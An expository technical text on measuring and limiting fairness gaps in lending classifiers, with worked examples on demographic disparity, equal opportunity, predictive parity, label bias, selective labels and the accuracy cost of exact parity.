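"Predictive disparity" needs similar care. Zeng and colleagues use it for the false positive gap because the matching parity condition is called predictive equality. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, use the same phrase for a whole family of measures:

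disparity(f) = β₀ E[f(X) | 𝓔₀] + β₁ E[f(X) | 𝓔₁]

Here E[f(X) | 𝓔₁] is the average prediction among people who meet condition 𝓔₁, such as belonging to group 1. With β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 1, the formula compares the two groups. If the conditions refer only to group membership, it gives DD. Also requiring Y = 1 gives DO, and requiring Y = 0 instead gives PD. The predictions may be decisions or risk scores. With β₀ = 0, the formula gives only the average prediction for group 1, which Coston and colleagues suggest for a decision maker who wants to lower a disadvantaged group's risk scores.

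### One cut-off, unequal gaps

DO and PD can both be large even if the lender applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose its scores are accurate and take only two values, a 90% or a 40% chance of repayment, and it approves anyone above 50%. Out of 100 applicants in each group, 50 in group 1 and 20 in group 0 have the high score.

| Who gets a loan | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
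| All applicants | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | DD = +0.30 |
| Those who would repay | 45 of 65 | 18 of 50 | DO = +0.33 |
| Those who would default | 5 of 35 | 2 of 50 | PD = +0.10 |

The true positive rate is low in group 0 because 32 of its 50 repayers have the low score. Such rates depend on how risk is distributed across the whole group, while the lender's standard concerns only people near the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. They argue that gaps in these rates between groups are an expected result of accurate scores and therefore poor evidence of discrimination. Closing the gaps would mean refusing some applicants in one group while approving riskier applicants in the other.

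This argument is much weaker if the lender could have obtained better scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its scores may be right on average, but the bank refuses creditworthy people who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. In the example above, 80 people in group 0 have the low score, and data on their incomes might identify many of the 32 who would repay. A large DO is then a sign that the lender knows too little about group 0. The three gaps can't show whether such data exist, so an investigator has to look at the scores and the features behind them.

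### Errors in the recorded outcome

Systematic errors in the recorded outcome, known as label bias, carry over into DO and PD. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this problem in American arrest records. Police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate Black defendants' risk of reoffending. Developers sometimes predict arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe those records are less biased.

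Label bias can conceal the unfairness it causes. Suppose credit files wrongly mark 40 of group 0's 60 refused repayers as defaulters, the lender refused them for that reason, and an auditor relies on the same files. The auditor counts only 160 repayers in group 0, of whom 140 got loans, and computes a true positive rate of 0.875. DO changes from +0.10 to −0.075, so the lender appears to favour the group it disadvantages. PD rises from 0.05 to about 0.07, because the 40 people now count as correctly refused defaulters. DD stays at 0.19.

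Ceccon and colleagues studied how label bias affects classifiers. In seven public datasets, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, trained ordinary classifiers on the altered data, and measured the gap in true positive rates on test data with the original labels. Four of their results, averaged over ten runs, are as follows.

| Dataset and comparison | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
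| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income), men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH (chest disease), men and women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS (no reoffence), white and Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), white people and others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The increases for Adult and NIH are statistically significant, and the changes for COMPAS and Folktables are not. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to proxies, features that reveal which group a person belongs to. In Adult and NIH, a separate classifier could predict gender almost perfectly from the other features. A model could therefore learn the false labels as a pattern specific to women. The features in COMPAS and Folktables reveal much less about race, and the false labels lowered the true positive rates of both groups.

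Removing the whole disadvantaged group from the training data changed the gap very little in most datasets, but in Adult it raised the gap between men and women to 0.21, as much as changing 20% of the labels did. More data about a group may therefore help little if its labels are wrong.

These experiments treat the original labels as the truth, which a real auditor often cannot do. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* simulates a bank that has only a biased proxy for repayment and uses it both to train a classifier and to correct its unfairness. Most of the corrections that adjust a trained classifier's output failed to meet any of the group criteria when the researchers used true repayment to check the results. DD is safer to measure because it doesn't use the outcome, but a classifier trained on biased labels can still have a large DD.

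### Outcomes that nobody observes

A real lender has a more basic problem, because it sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves. Its records would have no outcome for the 755 it refused. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that appear only after one of the possible decisions.

The simplest response is to ignore refused applicants. Coston and colleagues warn that this approach, called "known good-bad" in credit scoring, can be highly misleading about fairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that it always gives a DO of zero. Everyone in the remaining data got a loan, so the true positive rate is 480/480 in group 1 and 140/140 in group 0. PD is zero for the same reason. A lender could therefore discriminate severely and still get zero on both measures.

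Without further assumptions, the records restrict DO very little. If none of a group's refused applicants would have repaid, its true positive rate is 1. If all of them would have, the rate is 480/920 = 0.52 in group 1 and 140/455 = 0.31 in group 0. DO could therefore lie anywhere between −0.48 and +0.69. Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data restrict it to a range like this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes this approach and considers every admissible distribution of the missing outcomes.

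Lenders can narrow the range by using a second model to fill in the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show how this model's errors distort the gap. For each group,

measured true positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − rε/φ)

where r is the share of the group that the lender refuses, ε is the amount by which the second model overestimates repayment among them, and φ is the share of the group that counts as repayers after the model has filled in the gaps. Suppose the model is right about group 1 but predicts that only 35 of the 315 refused applicants in group 0 would repay, when 60 would. The measured true positive rate in group 0 is then 140/175 = 0.80, the same as in group 1, and DO appears to be zero. An error about 25 people has hidden the whole gap.

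Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to reduce the measured gap may exploit such errors without reducing the true gap. Their conditions for guaranteeing fairness therefore limit both the measured gap and the distortion. For a gap in accuracy, for example, each must be at most half the limit on the true gap.

Whether approved applicants' outcomes can be used to estimate those of refused applicants depends on how the lender made its decisions. Coston and colleagues assume that the recorded features account for any connection between the decision and the outcome, so approved applicants show how refused applicants with the same features would have behaved. The assumption fails if a loan officer refused someone because of an unrecorded interview. Even when it holds, the lender's records provide little evidence about kinds of applicants it has never approved.

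Valdrighi and colleagues' method encourages the lender to explore by varying its decisions enough to learn about more kinds of applicants. In partly simulated tests, the method was about as fair as a decision maker who knew every outcome. A real lender that explored would probably have to accept some extra defaults. It could measure DD without exploring, because DD requires no outcome data, and Valdrighi and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their study for this reason.

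### Precision and predictive parity

The lender's own loans are enough to compute one outcome-based rate, precision, which is the share of approved applicants who repay. Predictive parity requires the gap in precision to be zero, but here it is 0.857 − 0.757 = +0.10. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) note in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that measures based on approved applicants can be used more widely because repayment is unknown for rejected applicants.

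The difference between precision and the false positive rate was central to the dispute over COMPAS. As Corbett-Davies and Goel recount, ProPublica pointed to the higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The developers replied that false positive and false negative rates were the wrong measures, and that a given prediction was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. Both sides' figures could be correct, because an imperfect classifier generally can't equalise precision and both error rates at once when base rates differ.

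A precision gap is hard to interpret because it can arise even when both groups face the same standard. In a hiring example from *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), an employer applies the same rule to everyone's true qualifications, but the people it hires perform better on average in one group because more of that group's hires are far above the cut-off. The lender's DO suggests that it favours group 1, and its higher precision in that group doesn't necessarily mean that applicants in group 1 have to be safer to get a loan.

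Precision can also differ between groups in lending, even when the lender uses one cut-off for both. Suppose approved applicants have either a 90% or a 60% chance of repaying. If three-quarters of those in group 1 and one-quarter of those in group 0 have the higher chance, precision is 0.825 for group 1 and 0.675 for group 0.

Equal precision also permits an extreme difference in access to loans. If the lender approved everyone in group 1, its precision there would be 0.60. It could match this in group 0 by approving five people, three of whom would repay. The precision gap would be zero and DD would be +0.99. Yeom and Tschantz prove more generally that DD can come arbitrarily close to its maximum even if the groups have equal repayment rates among approved applicants and equal repayment rates among refused applicants.

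### Linearity

DD, DO and PD are all linear, which makes them easier to control than the precision gap. Each one is a weighted average of the classifier's decisions:

gap(f) = E[f(X, A) · w(X, A)]

Here f(X, A) is the probability that an applicant gets a loan, w(X, A) is a weight that may be positive or negative, and E is the average over all applicants. Zeng and colleagues derive the weights for all three gaps. For DD they are

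w = 1/P(A = 1) in group 1

w = −1/P(A = 0) in group 0

Two-thirds of the lender's applicants belong to group 1 and one-third to group 0, so the weights are 1.5 and −3. The weighted average is (560 × 1.5 − 185 × 3)/1,500 = 0.19, as before.

The weights for DO and PD also depend on η, the applicant's probability of repaying.

| Gap | Weight in group 1 | Weight in group 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DO | η/P(A = 1, Y = 1) = 2.5η | −η/P(A = 0, Y = 1) = −7.5η |
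| PD | (1 − η)/P(A = 1, Y = 0) = 3.75(1 − η) | −(1 − η)/P(A = 0, Y = 0) = −5(1 − η) |

Approving a member of group 0 who has a 90% chance of repaying reduces disparity of opportunity (DO) nine times as much as approving one who has a 10% chance. For predictive disparity (PD), approving the member with the 10% chance has nine times the effect of approving the one with the 90% chance.

Zeng and colleagues use these weights to find the most accurate classifier under a limit on a gap. When the scores vary smoothly, the lender approves an applicant if

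η > ½ + (t/2)w

where t is chosen to meet the limit. For DO and PD, as for DD, this produces a separate cut-off for each group. If t is 0.05, for example, the cut-offs for reducing DO are about 0.53 in group 1 and 0.42 in group 0, and those for reducing PD are about 0.54 and 0.43.

Precision has no such fixed weights, because its denominator is the number of approvals, which changes with the lender's decisions. Suppose a lender using one rule would approve 10 members of a group, of whom 9 repay, and using another would approve 190, of whom 95 repay. The precisions are 0.90 and 0.50. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose the rule, it will on average approve 100 people, of whom 52 repay, so its precision will be about 0.52, far below the midpoint of 0.70. The selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate would each be exactly halfway between their values under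 the two rules.

Zeng and colleagues (2022) could not find the best classifier under predictive parity with the method that works for DD, DO and PD. They prove that group-specific cut-offs are still optimal if the unconstrained classifier's precision in every group is at least as high as the highest base rate. Otherwise, the most accurate classifier with equal precision may refuse a group's best applicants and approve weaker ones.

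This can happen when one group is exceptionally well qualified. If the classifier approved that group's best members, other groups could match its precision only if many of their good applicants were rejected. The classifier instead chooses weaker members of the strong group, which lowers the precision the other groups have to match. Zeng and colleagues recommend a different fairness measure in such cases.

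### Which gap fits which beliefs

Yeom and Tschantz connect the choice of measure to people's beliefs about the data. They distinguish the recorded outcome from the quality that decision makers care about, which they call the construct. A university, for example, wants students who will succeed, but it may record only whether they graduate within six years. People usually can't observe the construct, so they have to make assumptions about it.

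Yeom and Tschantz's basic requirement is that a classifier should not amplify disparity, meaning that the absolute value of DD should be no larger than the difference between the groups in the construct. Someone who holds what they call the "We're All Equal" worldview believes that the groups are equal in the construct, and should therefore want DD to be zero. That person would blame biased measurement for the difference between the lender's recorded base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, and would see no justification for a DD of 0.19.

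Someone who believes the records are accurate has no such reason to want a DD of zero, which would rule out perfect decisions. Yeom and Tschantz show that equalized odds fits this worldview. If DO and PD are both zero, the classifier can't amplify disparity, and a perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. A DO of zero is not enough by itself, since a lender could still approve every defaulter in group 1 and none in group 0. If the records are in fact biased, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify disparity.

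Many people will hold a view somewhere in between. Yeom and Tschantz write α for the share of the recorded difference that is real, and they propose the test

|DD| ≤ α × |difference in recorded base rates|

The lender's recorded base rates differ by 0.20, so its DD of 0.19 passes only if α is at least 0.95. Someone who thinks half of the recorded difference is real would accept a DD of at most 0.10. Someone who trusts the records completely could accept the lender's DD but still object to its DO, because the lender refuses creditworthy applicants more often in group 0.

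The lender's tables don't determine α. Two people can agree on every number in them and still disagree about whether a DD of 0.19 is acceptable. They would need outside evidence, such as a study of how credit agencies record late payments, to settle the matter. Yeom and Tschantz also accept that amplifying a disparity may be fair when it helps to correct a historical wrong. They treat a failed test as a reason to investigate and deliberately offer no algorithm for passing it, because forcing a classifier to pass could remove the symptom without fixing the cause.

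## Why exact parity can cost accuracy, and what a tolerance saves

Even people who want a gap to be small may hesitate to require that it be exactly zero. Zeng and colleagues allow any gap up to a tolerance δ, because perfect fairness may demand a large sacrifice of accuracy. They give this reason in one sentence, but the full argument has four premises:

1. When two groups differ, the most accurate rule usually leaves a gap between them.
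2. Closing the gap means moving each group's cut-off away from one half, which adds mistakes.
3. The last part of the gap costs the most accuracy to close.
4. The accuracy lost in closing that last part is worth more than the equality gained.

If all four are true, a limited gap is better than no gap. We can prove mathematically that closing the gap adds mistakes and, in a slightly weaker form, that closing the last part adds the most. How many mistakes it adds depends on the data, and people have to decide from their own values how much equality is worth.

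### Why the most accurate rule leaves a gap

The lender's two tables aren't enough to calculate how much accuracy would be lost under parity, because they don't include each applicant's probability of repaying. A hypothetical second lender knows these probabilities exactly and has two groups of equal size. In group 1 the probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and in group 0 they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. The base rates are again 0.60 and 0.40.

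The lender makes the fewest mistakes by approving every applicant whose probability of repaying, η, is above one half. It then approves 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0, so demographic disparity (DD) is 0.25. The error rate is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is 0.2875 in each group.

The gap arises because a larger share of group 1 lies above the cut-off. If groups differ but have equal shares above one half, the most accurate rule leaves no gap in selection rates. Disparity of opportunity (DO) and predictive disparity (PD) depend heavily on how well the lender can predict repayment. The next table compares three lenders whose groups have the same base rates.

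| What the lender knows | Error rate | DD | DO | PD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities that range evenly, as above | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| A probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for each applicant | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Every outcome in advance | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0 have a probability of 0.9. Sharper predictions reduce mistakes, DO, and PD. But DD hardly changes, because even perfect predictions reproduce the difference in base rates.

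This is a serious objection to using the accuracy argument for DO or PD, because a lender that treats its predictions as fixed might loosen its tolerance when it should be collecting better data. But better data does not always narrow the gap. If the lender in the top row learned every outcome in group 1 and nothing new about group 0, its error rate would halve to 0.14, but DO would rise from 0.17 to 0.39. To narrow the gap, the data has to improve predictions for the group with the lower true positive rate. Until it does, the lender has to choose between accuracy and a smaller gap using the data it has.

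### Why moving the cut-offs adds mistakes

Zeng and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to limit DD is to give each group its own cut-off. A short version of the proof starts from the effect of a single approval, which changes the expected number of mistakes from η to 1 − η, a difference of 1 − 2η. If f is the probability that an applicant gets a loan, the error rate is

R(f) = constant + E[f · (1 − 2η)]

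DD is E[f · w], with the weights given earlier: 1/p₁ in group 1 and −1/p₀ in group 0, where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' population shares. Suppose the most accurate rule has a DD above δ. Now add a penalty of t for each unit of DD, with t above zero:

R(f) + t · DD(f) = constant + E[f · (1 − 2η + tw)]

The lender minimises this sum by approving exactly those applicants for whom the bracket is negative. It therefore approves an applicant in group a if

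η > ½ + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a)

The factor 2a − 1 is +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0, so the cut-off rises in group 1 and falls in group 0. If the probabilities vary smoothly, some value of t makes the gap exactly δ. Call the resulting rule f_t. For any other classifier f whose DD is at most δ,

R(f_t) + tδ ≤ R(f) + t · DD(f) ≤ R(f) + tδ

and so R(f_t) ≤ R(f). No classifier within the tolerance makes fewer mistakes. If the most accurate rule favours group 0, the same proof works with the groups swapped. Zeng and colleagues reach the result through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the test most likely to detect an effect at a given rate of false alarms.

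In the example, each group is half the population, so the cut-offs are ½ + t and ½ − t, and DD is 0.25 − 2.5t. Exact parity requires t = 0.1. The lender then approves half of each group, those above 0.6 in group 1 and those above 0.4 in group 0.

Everyone whose decision changes has a probability of repaying, η, between one half and the new cut-off. The lender used to make the decision more likely to be right for these people, and it now makes the other one. Each change adds |2η − 1| expected mistakes. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the lender newly refuses 625 people in group 1, of whom about 344 would repay and 281 would default. It also newly approves 625 people in group 0, of whom about 281 would repay and 344 would default. Each group has about 63 more mistakes, and the overall error rate rises from 0.2875 to 0.30.

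When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's cut-off moves further. One approval changes the smaller group's selection rate by more, so the lender can approve an applicant there who is less likely to repay for the same effect on the gap. At the two cut-offs, the number of mistakes added per unit of gap closed is t in both groups.

The 2024 version of the paper contains an error in its DD rule. Its general theorem gives the shift as t/(2p_a), but a corollary for the three common measures prints it as t/p_a. The corollary keeps the 2 in its definition of t, so it contradicts the theorem. Sakata and Fukuchi write the same cut-off on the log-odds scale, and converting it to a probability also gives a shift of t/(2p_a). Using the printed rule with t = 0.1 would put the example's cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.3 and turn a DD of +0.25 into −0.25. A program that used the printed rule throughout its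 search for t would find half the value and still reach the correct cut-offs.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed in 2017 that group-specific cut-offs are optimal for exact parity, but did not give their precise form. According to Zeng and colleagues, Menon and Williamson's 2018 paper, *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, linked demographic parity and equality of opportunity to cost-sensitive classification, in which the two kinds of mistake are weighted differently. It also considered approximate parity, again without an explicit formula. In those terms, a lender would choose a cut-off of 0.6 in group 1 if it thought a default was 1.5 times as bad as refusing someone who would repay, and a cut-off of 0.4 in group 0 if it thought a default was only two-thirds as bad.

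If a lender's two kinds of mistake have unequal costs, the proof still works with cost in place of the number of mistakes. The cut-offs then move away from the lender's usual cut-off instead of from one half.

The law may also forbid the lender from using group membership in its decisions. Zeng and colleagues show that the cut-off for DD then depends on how strongly an applicant's other features suggest one group. With equal groups, the cut-off is ½ + 0.8t for someone whose features imply a 90% chance of belonging to group 1, and ½ for someone equally likely to belong to either group. A lender allowed to use group membership could always ignore it, so this restriction can't reduce the lowest possible error rate at any tolerance.

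In all of these calculations, a mistake is a prediction that disagrees with the recorded outcome. If the records are biased, parity can appear to raise the error rate when it actually lowers it. Suppose both groups have the same true probabilities, but the records understate each of group 0's by 0.2. Exact parity would reduce the true error rate from 0.3125 to 0.30, while an auditor using the records would measure an increase from 0.2875 to 0.30.

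### Why the last part of the gap costs the most

In the example, moving each cut-off by t adds 1.25t² to the error rate. A gap of δ requires t = 0.4(0.25 − δ), so

added error = 0.2(0.25 − δ)²

| Tolerance δ | Cut-offs in groups 1 and 0 | Selection rates | Added error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 56.25% and 43.75% | 0.0031 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 55% and 45% | 0.0045 |
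| 0.05 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.0080 |
| 0 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 0.0125 |

Closing half the gap adds a quarter as much error as closing all of it. Narrowing the gap from 0.25 to 0.24 adds only 0.00002 to the error rate, because the lender changes its decisions only for people whose chances are close to even. Narrowing it from 0.01 to 0 adds 0.00098, or 49 times as much, because the lender is then changing its decisions for people whose chances are nearly 60% or just over 40%.

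Sakata and Fukuchi express the accuracy that a looser tolerance recovers as an average of |2η − 1| over people whose η falls in a given interval. In the example, loosening δ from 0 to 0.10 restores the original decisions for people in group 1 with η between 0.56 and 0.60 and people in group 0 with η between 0.40 and 0.44. These people make up 5% of the applicants, and their average |2η − 1| is 0.16, so the error rate falls by 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008.

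A similar pattern holds for any population. Let T(δ) be the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with a gap of absolute size at most δ. Take a classifier f₁ that reaches T(δ₁) within a tolerance of δ₁, and another, f₂, that reaches T(δ₂) within δ₂. For each applicant, let the lender use f₁ with probability λ and f₂ otherwise. The error rate of this mixture is λT(δ₁) + (1 − λ)T(δ₂). DD, DO and PD are linear, so the mixture's gap is the same weighted average of the two signed gaps, and its size is at most λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂. The best classifier at that tolerance must do at least as well as the mixture:

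T(λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂) ≤ λT(δ₁) + (1 − λ)T(δ₂)

If no classifier reaches the minimum exactly, the same steps work with classifiers that come arbitrarily close. A function with this property is convex, meaning that between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. Zeng and colleagues prove convexity by following the cut-offs as t changes, while the mixing proof needs no smooth probabilities. The mixing proof would fail for the precision gap, because that gap is not linear.

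Because T is convex, each step towards parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the previous step of the same size. If the most accurate rule has a gap of size D, a tolerance of δ therefore avoids at least the fraction δ/D of the accuracy loss from exact parity. A tolerance of half the gap avoids at least half the loss, and in the example it avoids three-quarters.

However, a straight line is also convex, so closing the last part of the gap doesn't always add more errors than closing the first. The lender whose applicants all have a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of repaying has such a line. To narrow the gap, it must refuse people with a 90% chance of repaying or approve people with a 10% chance, and each change, including the first, adds 0.8 expected mistakes. Exact parity in selection rates raises its error rate from 0.10 to 0.20, and closing half the gap raises it to 0.15. This lender has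 the same base rates and DD as the one in the example, but parity adds eight times as many errors because none of its applicants has a close to even chance of repaying.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the measure. In the example, the lender can make DO zero with cut-offs of about 0.56 and 0.43. This raises the error rate by about 0.0056, less than half the increase from making DD zero, and leaves a DD of about 0.08.

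T describes the best possible classifiers, so a lender whose classifier falls short of them may be able to find another that is equally accurate and has a smaller gap. The trade-off also depends on the features. Sakata and Fukuchi train a model to produce features that place people near the cut-offs of the fairest classifier, so that loosening the tolerance slightly recovers more accuracy. On real datasets, this gave a better trade-off than adjusting the cut-offs of an ordinary model.

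### How large the cost is in experiments

Zeng and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in a simulation. They drew each person's features from a normal distribution that depended on group and outcome, so they could calculate the accuracy of the best possible classifier at each tolerance.

| Tolerance δ | Accuracy with a limit on DD | Accuracy with a limit on DO | Accuracy with a limit on PD |
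| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.727 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.736 | 0.745 | 0.751 |
| 0.2 | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.756 |
| 0.3 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.758 |

A tolerance of 0.1 recovers 0.9 percentage points of accuracy for DD, 1.4 for DO and 0.8 for PD. The next two steps recover only 0.8 and 0.4 points for DO, and 0.5 and 0.2 for PD, so closing the last part of the gap clearly loses the most accuracy in both cases. For DD, the three steps recover 0.9, 1.0 and 0.7 points. A convex curve can't have a smaller first step than second, but rounding to three decimals could produce this difference. The DD curve is close to a straight line between tolerances of 0 and 0.2, so the simulation provides little evidence that removing the last part of DD reduces accuracy especially sharply.

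The printed description of the simulation gives the shares of the four combinations of group and outcome as 0.49, 0.3, 0.12 and 0.18, which add up to 1.09 instead of 1. The 0.3, for members of group 1 whose outcome is 0, is probably a misprint for 0.21. With that value the shares add up to 1, group 1 is 70% of the population, and the two groups' base rates are 0.7 and 0.4.

Trained models can come close to the best possible accuracy in this setting. Zeng and colleagues also trained logistic regression models on 10,000 simulated people, using three methods based on their formula. The first changes the mix of the training data, the second changes the weight given to mistakes in each group, and the third moves the cut-offs after training. With a DD tolerance of 0.1, the first reached an accuracy of 0.735 and the other two matched the theoretical best of 0.736. At exact parity, all three reached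 0.722, slightly below the theoretical best of 0.727. Logistic regression suits these simulated data well, so results on real data may be less favourable.

A steep loss of accuracy near parity can also come from the training method. On real datasets, Zeng and colleagues found that the accuracy of a rival method dropped suddenly as the gap approached zero. They suspect this happens because the method replaces the absolute value, which has a corner at zero, with a smooth approximation. A lender that saw only this method's results could overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by requiring exact parity.

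Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, studied predictions of a number, such as income, instead of a yes-or-no decision. Exact parity here means that the predictions have the same distribution in every group. To measure a gap, they compare people at the same rank in their own groups, for example the median member of each, and combine the differences across all ranks. For two groups with shares r₁ and r₂, one of their measures leads to a simple formula. If D is the root-mean-square difference across ranks and ε is the tolerance, their solution adds

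r₁r₂(D − ε)²

to the average squared error. This has the same form as the added error in the lending example, so closing half the gap again costs a quarter of the full amount.

Simulations by Wang and colleagues fit the formula. In 50 repetitions with 2,000 people each, they trained separate models for two groups, adjusted the predictions on a second sample and measured the results on a third. Removing almost half the gap increased squared error about a quarter as much as exact parity did. In a single run with three groups, a tolerance of half the original gap recovered 75% of the accuracy lost under exact parity.

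They also ran one simulated classification test with 4,000 people, measuring the gap between the groups' scores on the log-odds scale. Reducing the gap from 1.93 to 1.26 lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%, and reducing it further to 0.32 lowered accuracy to 70.2%. Per unit of gap removed, the second reduction lowered accuracy about one and a half times as much as the first.

In Californian census data from 2018, exact parity reduced accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues predicted the incomes of 207,019 adults from features such as education, occupation and working hours, and compared white adults with all others. The unadjusted model accounted for 58.2% of the variation in the logarithm of income. Adjusting for exact parity removed more than 90% of the gap and lowered this figure by 0.78 percentage points. A tolerance of about half the gap recovered about 61% of that loss, less than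 the three-quarters given by the formula. Part of the difference arises because the software skips one of its steps when no adjustment is needed, which gives the unadjusted model a small advantage. These results come from a single split of the data, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, reports much larger losses of accuracy. Narla applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which chooses new cut-offs for an already trained model, in eight evaluations from criminal justice to education. Five of them allowed a comparison of accuracy before and after.

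| Evaluation | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- |
| Law school (passing the bar exam) | 0.010 to 0.159 |
| Healthcare use | 0.071 to 0.133 |
| School mathematics | 0.076 for two of the models |
| COMPAS (reoffending) and Folktables (income) | 0.035 or less, with a slight gain for one model |

These figures don't isolate the effect of parity on accuracy. As Narla explains, the original models used their default cut-offs, while the new cut-offs maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. This change can lower ordinary accuracy by itself. Suppose 90% of students pass an exam. Predicting that everyone will pass is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. A model that correctly identifies 80% of those who pass and 80% of those who fail has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but its ordinary accuracy is 10 points lower, even without a parity constraint.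 Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects. The evaluations also did not vary the tolerance, so they can't show whether closing the last part of the gap reduced accuracy the most.

A tolerance can also prevent corrections that widen an already small gap. In four cases the original selection gap was below 0.05, and in three of them the correction widened it. In one agricultural lending model, the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender would have left all four models unchanged, since the best shift is zero when the gap is within the limit.

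Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani argued in 2021 that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is often negligible in public policy. The Californian result and the small losses for COMPAS and Folktables are consistent with this, though a change of objective also affects those losses. If exact parity lowers accuracy by almost nothing, a tolerance preserves almost no accuracy, and accuracy is a weak reason to accept a gap. In the lending examples, parity in selection rates lowered accuracy by 1.25 percentage points for one lender and 10 points for another, although both had the same gap to close. No general figure can therefore settle the matter, and a lender would have to estimate the curve for its own applicants.

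### How much a smaller gap is worth

Suppose a lender knows its curve exactly. Moving from a tolerance of 0.10 to exact parity adds 80 mistakes among the example's 10,000 applicants. The lender approves 250 more people in group 0, of whom 105 repay and 145 default. It refuses 250 more people in group 1, of whom 145 would have repaid and 105 would have defaulted. Overall, 40 fewer creditworthy people get loans and 40 more borrowers default. In return, the selection rates change from 45% in group 0 and 55% in group 1 to 50% in both.

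No theorem shows whether this is a good exchange. The error rate counts every mistake equally, whoever it harms. Someone who thinks that past discrimination has kept group 0 out of the credit market may care more about its 105 new successful borrowers than about the 145 people refused in group 1. Someone else may think it wrong to refuse an applicant with a 58% chance of repaying while approving one with a 42% chance. Others regard equal rates as a right and would refuse to trade any equality for accuracy.

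For people who do accept such an exchange, the curve shows where they disagree. Let v be the rise in the error rate, in percentage points, that a person would accept to narrow the gap by one point. Narrowing the gap slightly further raises the error rate by t points per point of gap, so this person should continue until t reaches v. In the example, t is 0.1 at exact parity. Someone with a v of 0.04 would stop at a gap of 0.15, while anyone with a v of 0.1 or more would close the gap completely. They can therefore disagree about whether the last part of the gap is worth closing while accepting the same mathematics.

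The curve in the example also gives a reason to close some of the gap. Because t starts at zero, the first reduction sacrifices almost no accuracy, so anyone who places any value on a smaller gap should want it. For the lender whose applicants all have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, however, every reduction lowers accuracy by 0.4 per unit of gap. A person should therefore leave that gap alone if their v is below 0.4 and close it completely if it is above, and nobody would do better with a tolerance in between.

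## Several gaps at once: how they are linked and why the largest counts

A lender that closes one gap also changes the others. In the example where applicants' chances of repaying range evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 0, the lender's most accurate rule has a demographic disparity (DD) of +0.25, and its disparity of opportunity (DO) and predictive disparity (PD) are both +0.17. When the lender brings DD to zero with cut-offs of 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0, DO and PD both become −0.08. It now approves 67% of repayers in group 1 and 75% in group 0, so the disadvantage among repayers has moved from group 0 to group 1.

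People who want to limit several gaps therefore need to know which combinations are possible and how to turn several numbers into one verdict.

### The equation that links the gaps

A group's selection rate depends on its base rate and on how the lender treats repayers and defaulters. Write π for the base rate, T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate. In each group,

selection rate = πT + (1 − π)F

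DD is this quantity for group 1 minus the same quantity for group 0. A difference between two products splits into two parts:

π₁T₁ − π₀T₀ = π̄(T₁ − T₀) + T̄(π₁ − π₀)

A bar means the simple average of the two groups' values. Splitting (1 − π)F in the same way and adding the results gives

DD = π̄·DO + (1 − π̄)·PD + (π₁ − π₀)(T̄ − F̄)

The lender with 1,500 applicants has base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70, and false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.15. The three terms are 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for the gap in true positive rates, 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the gap in false positive rates, and 0.20 × 0.575 = 0.115 for the gap in base rates. They add up to the lender's DD of 0.19.

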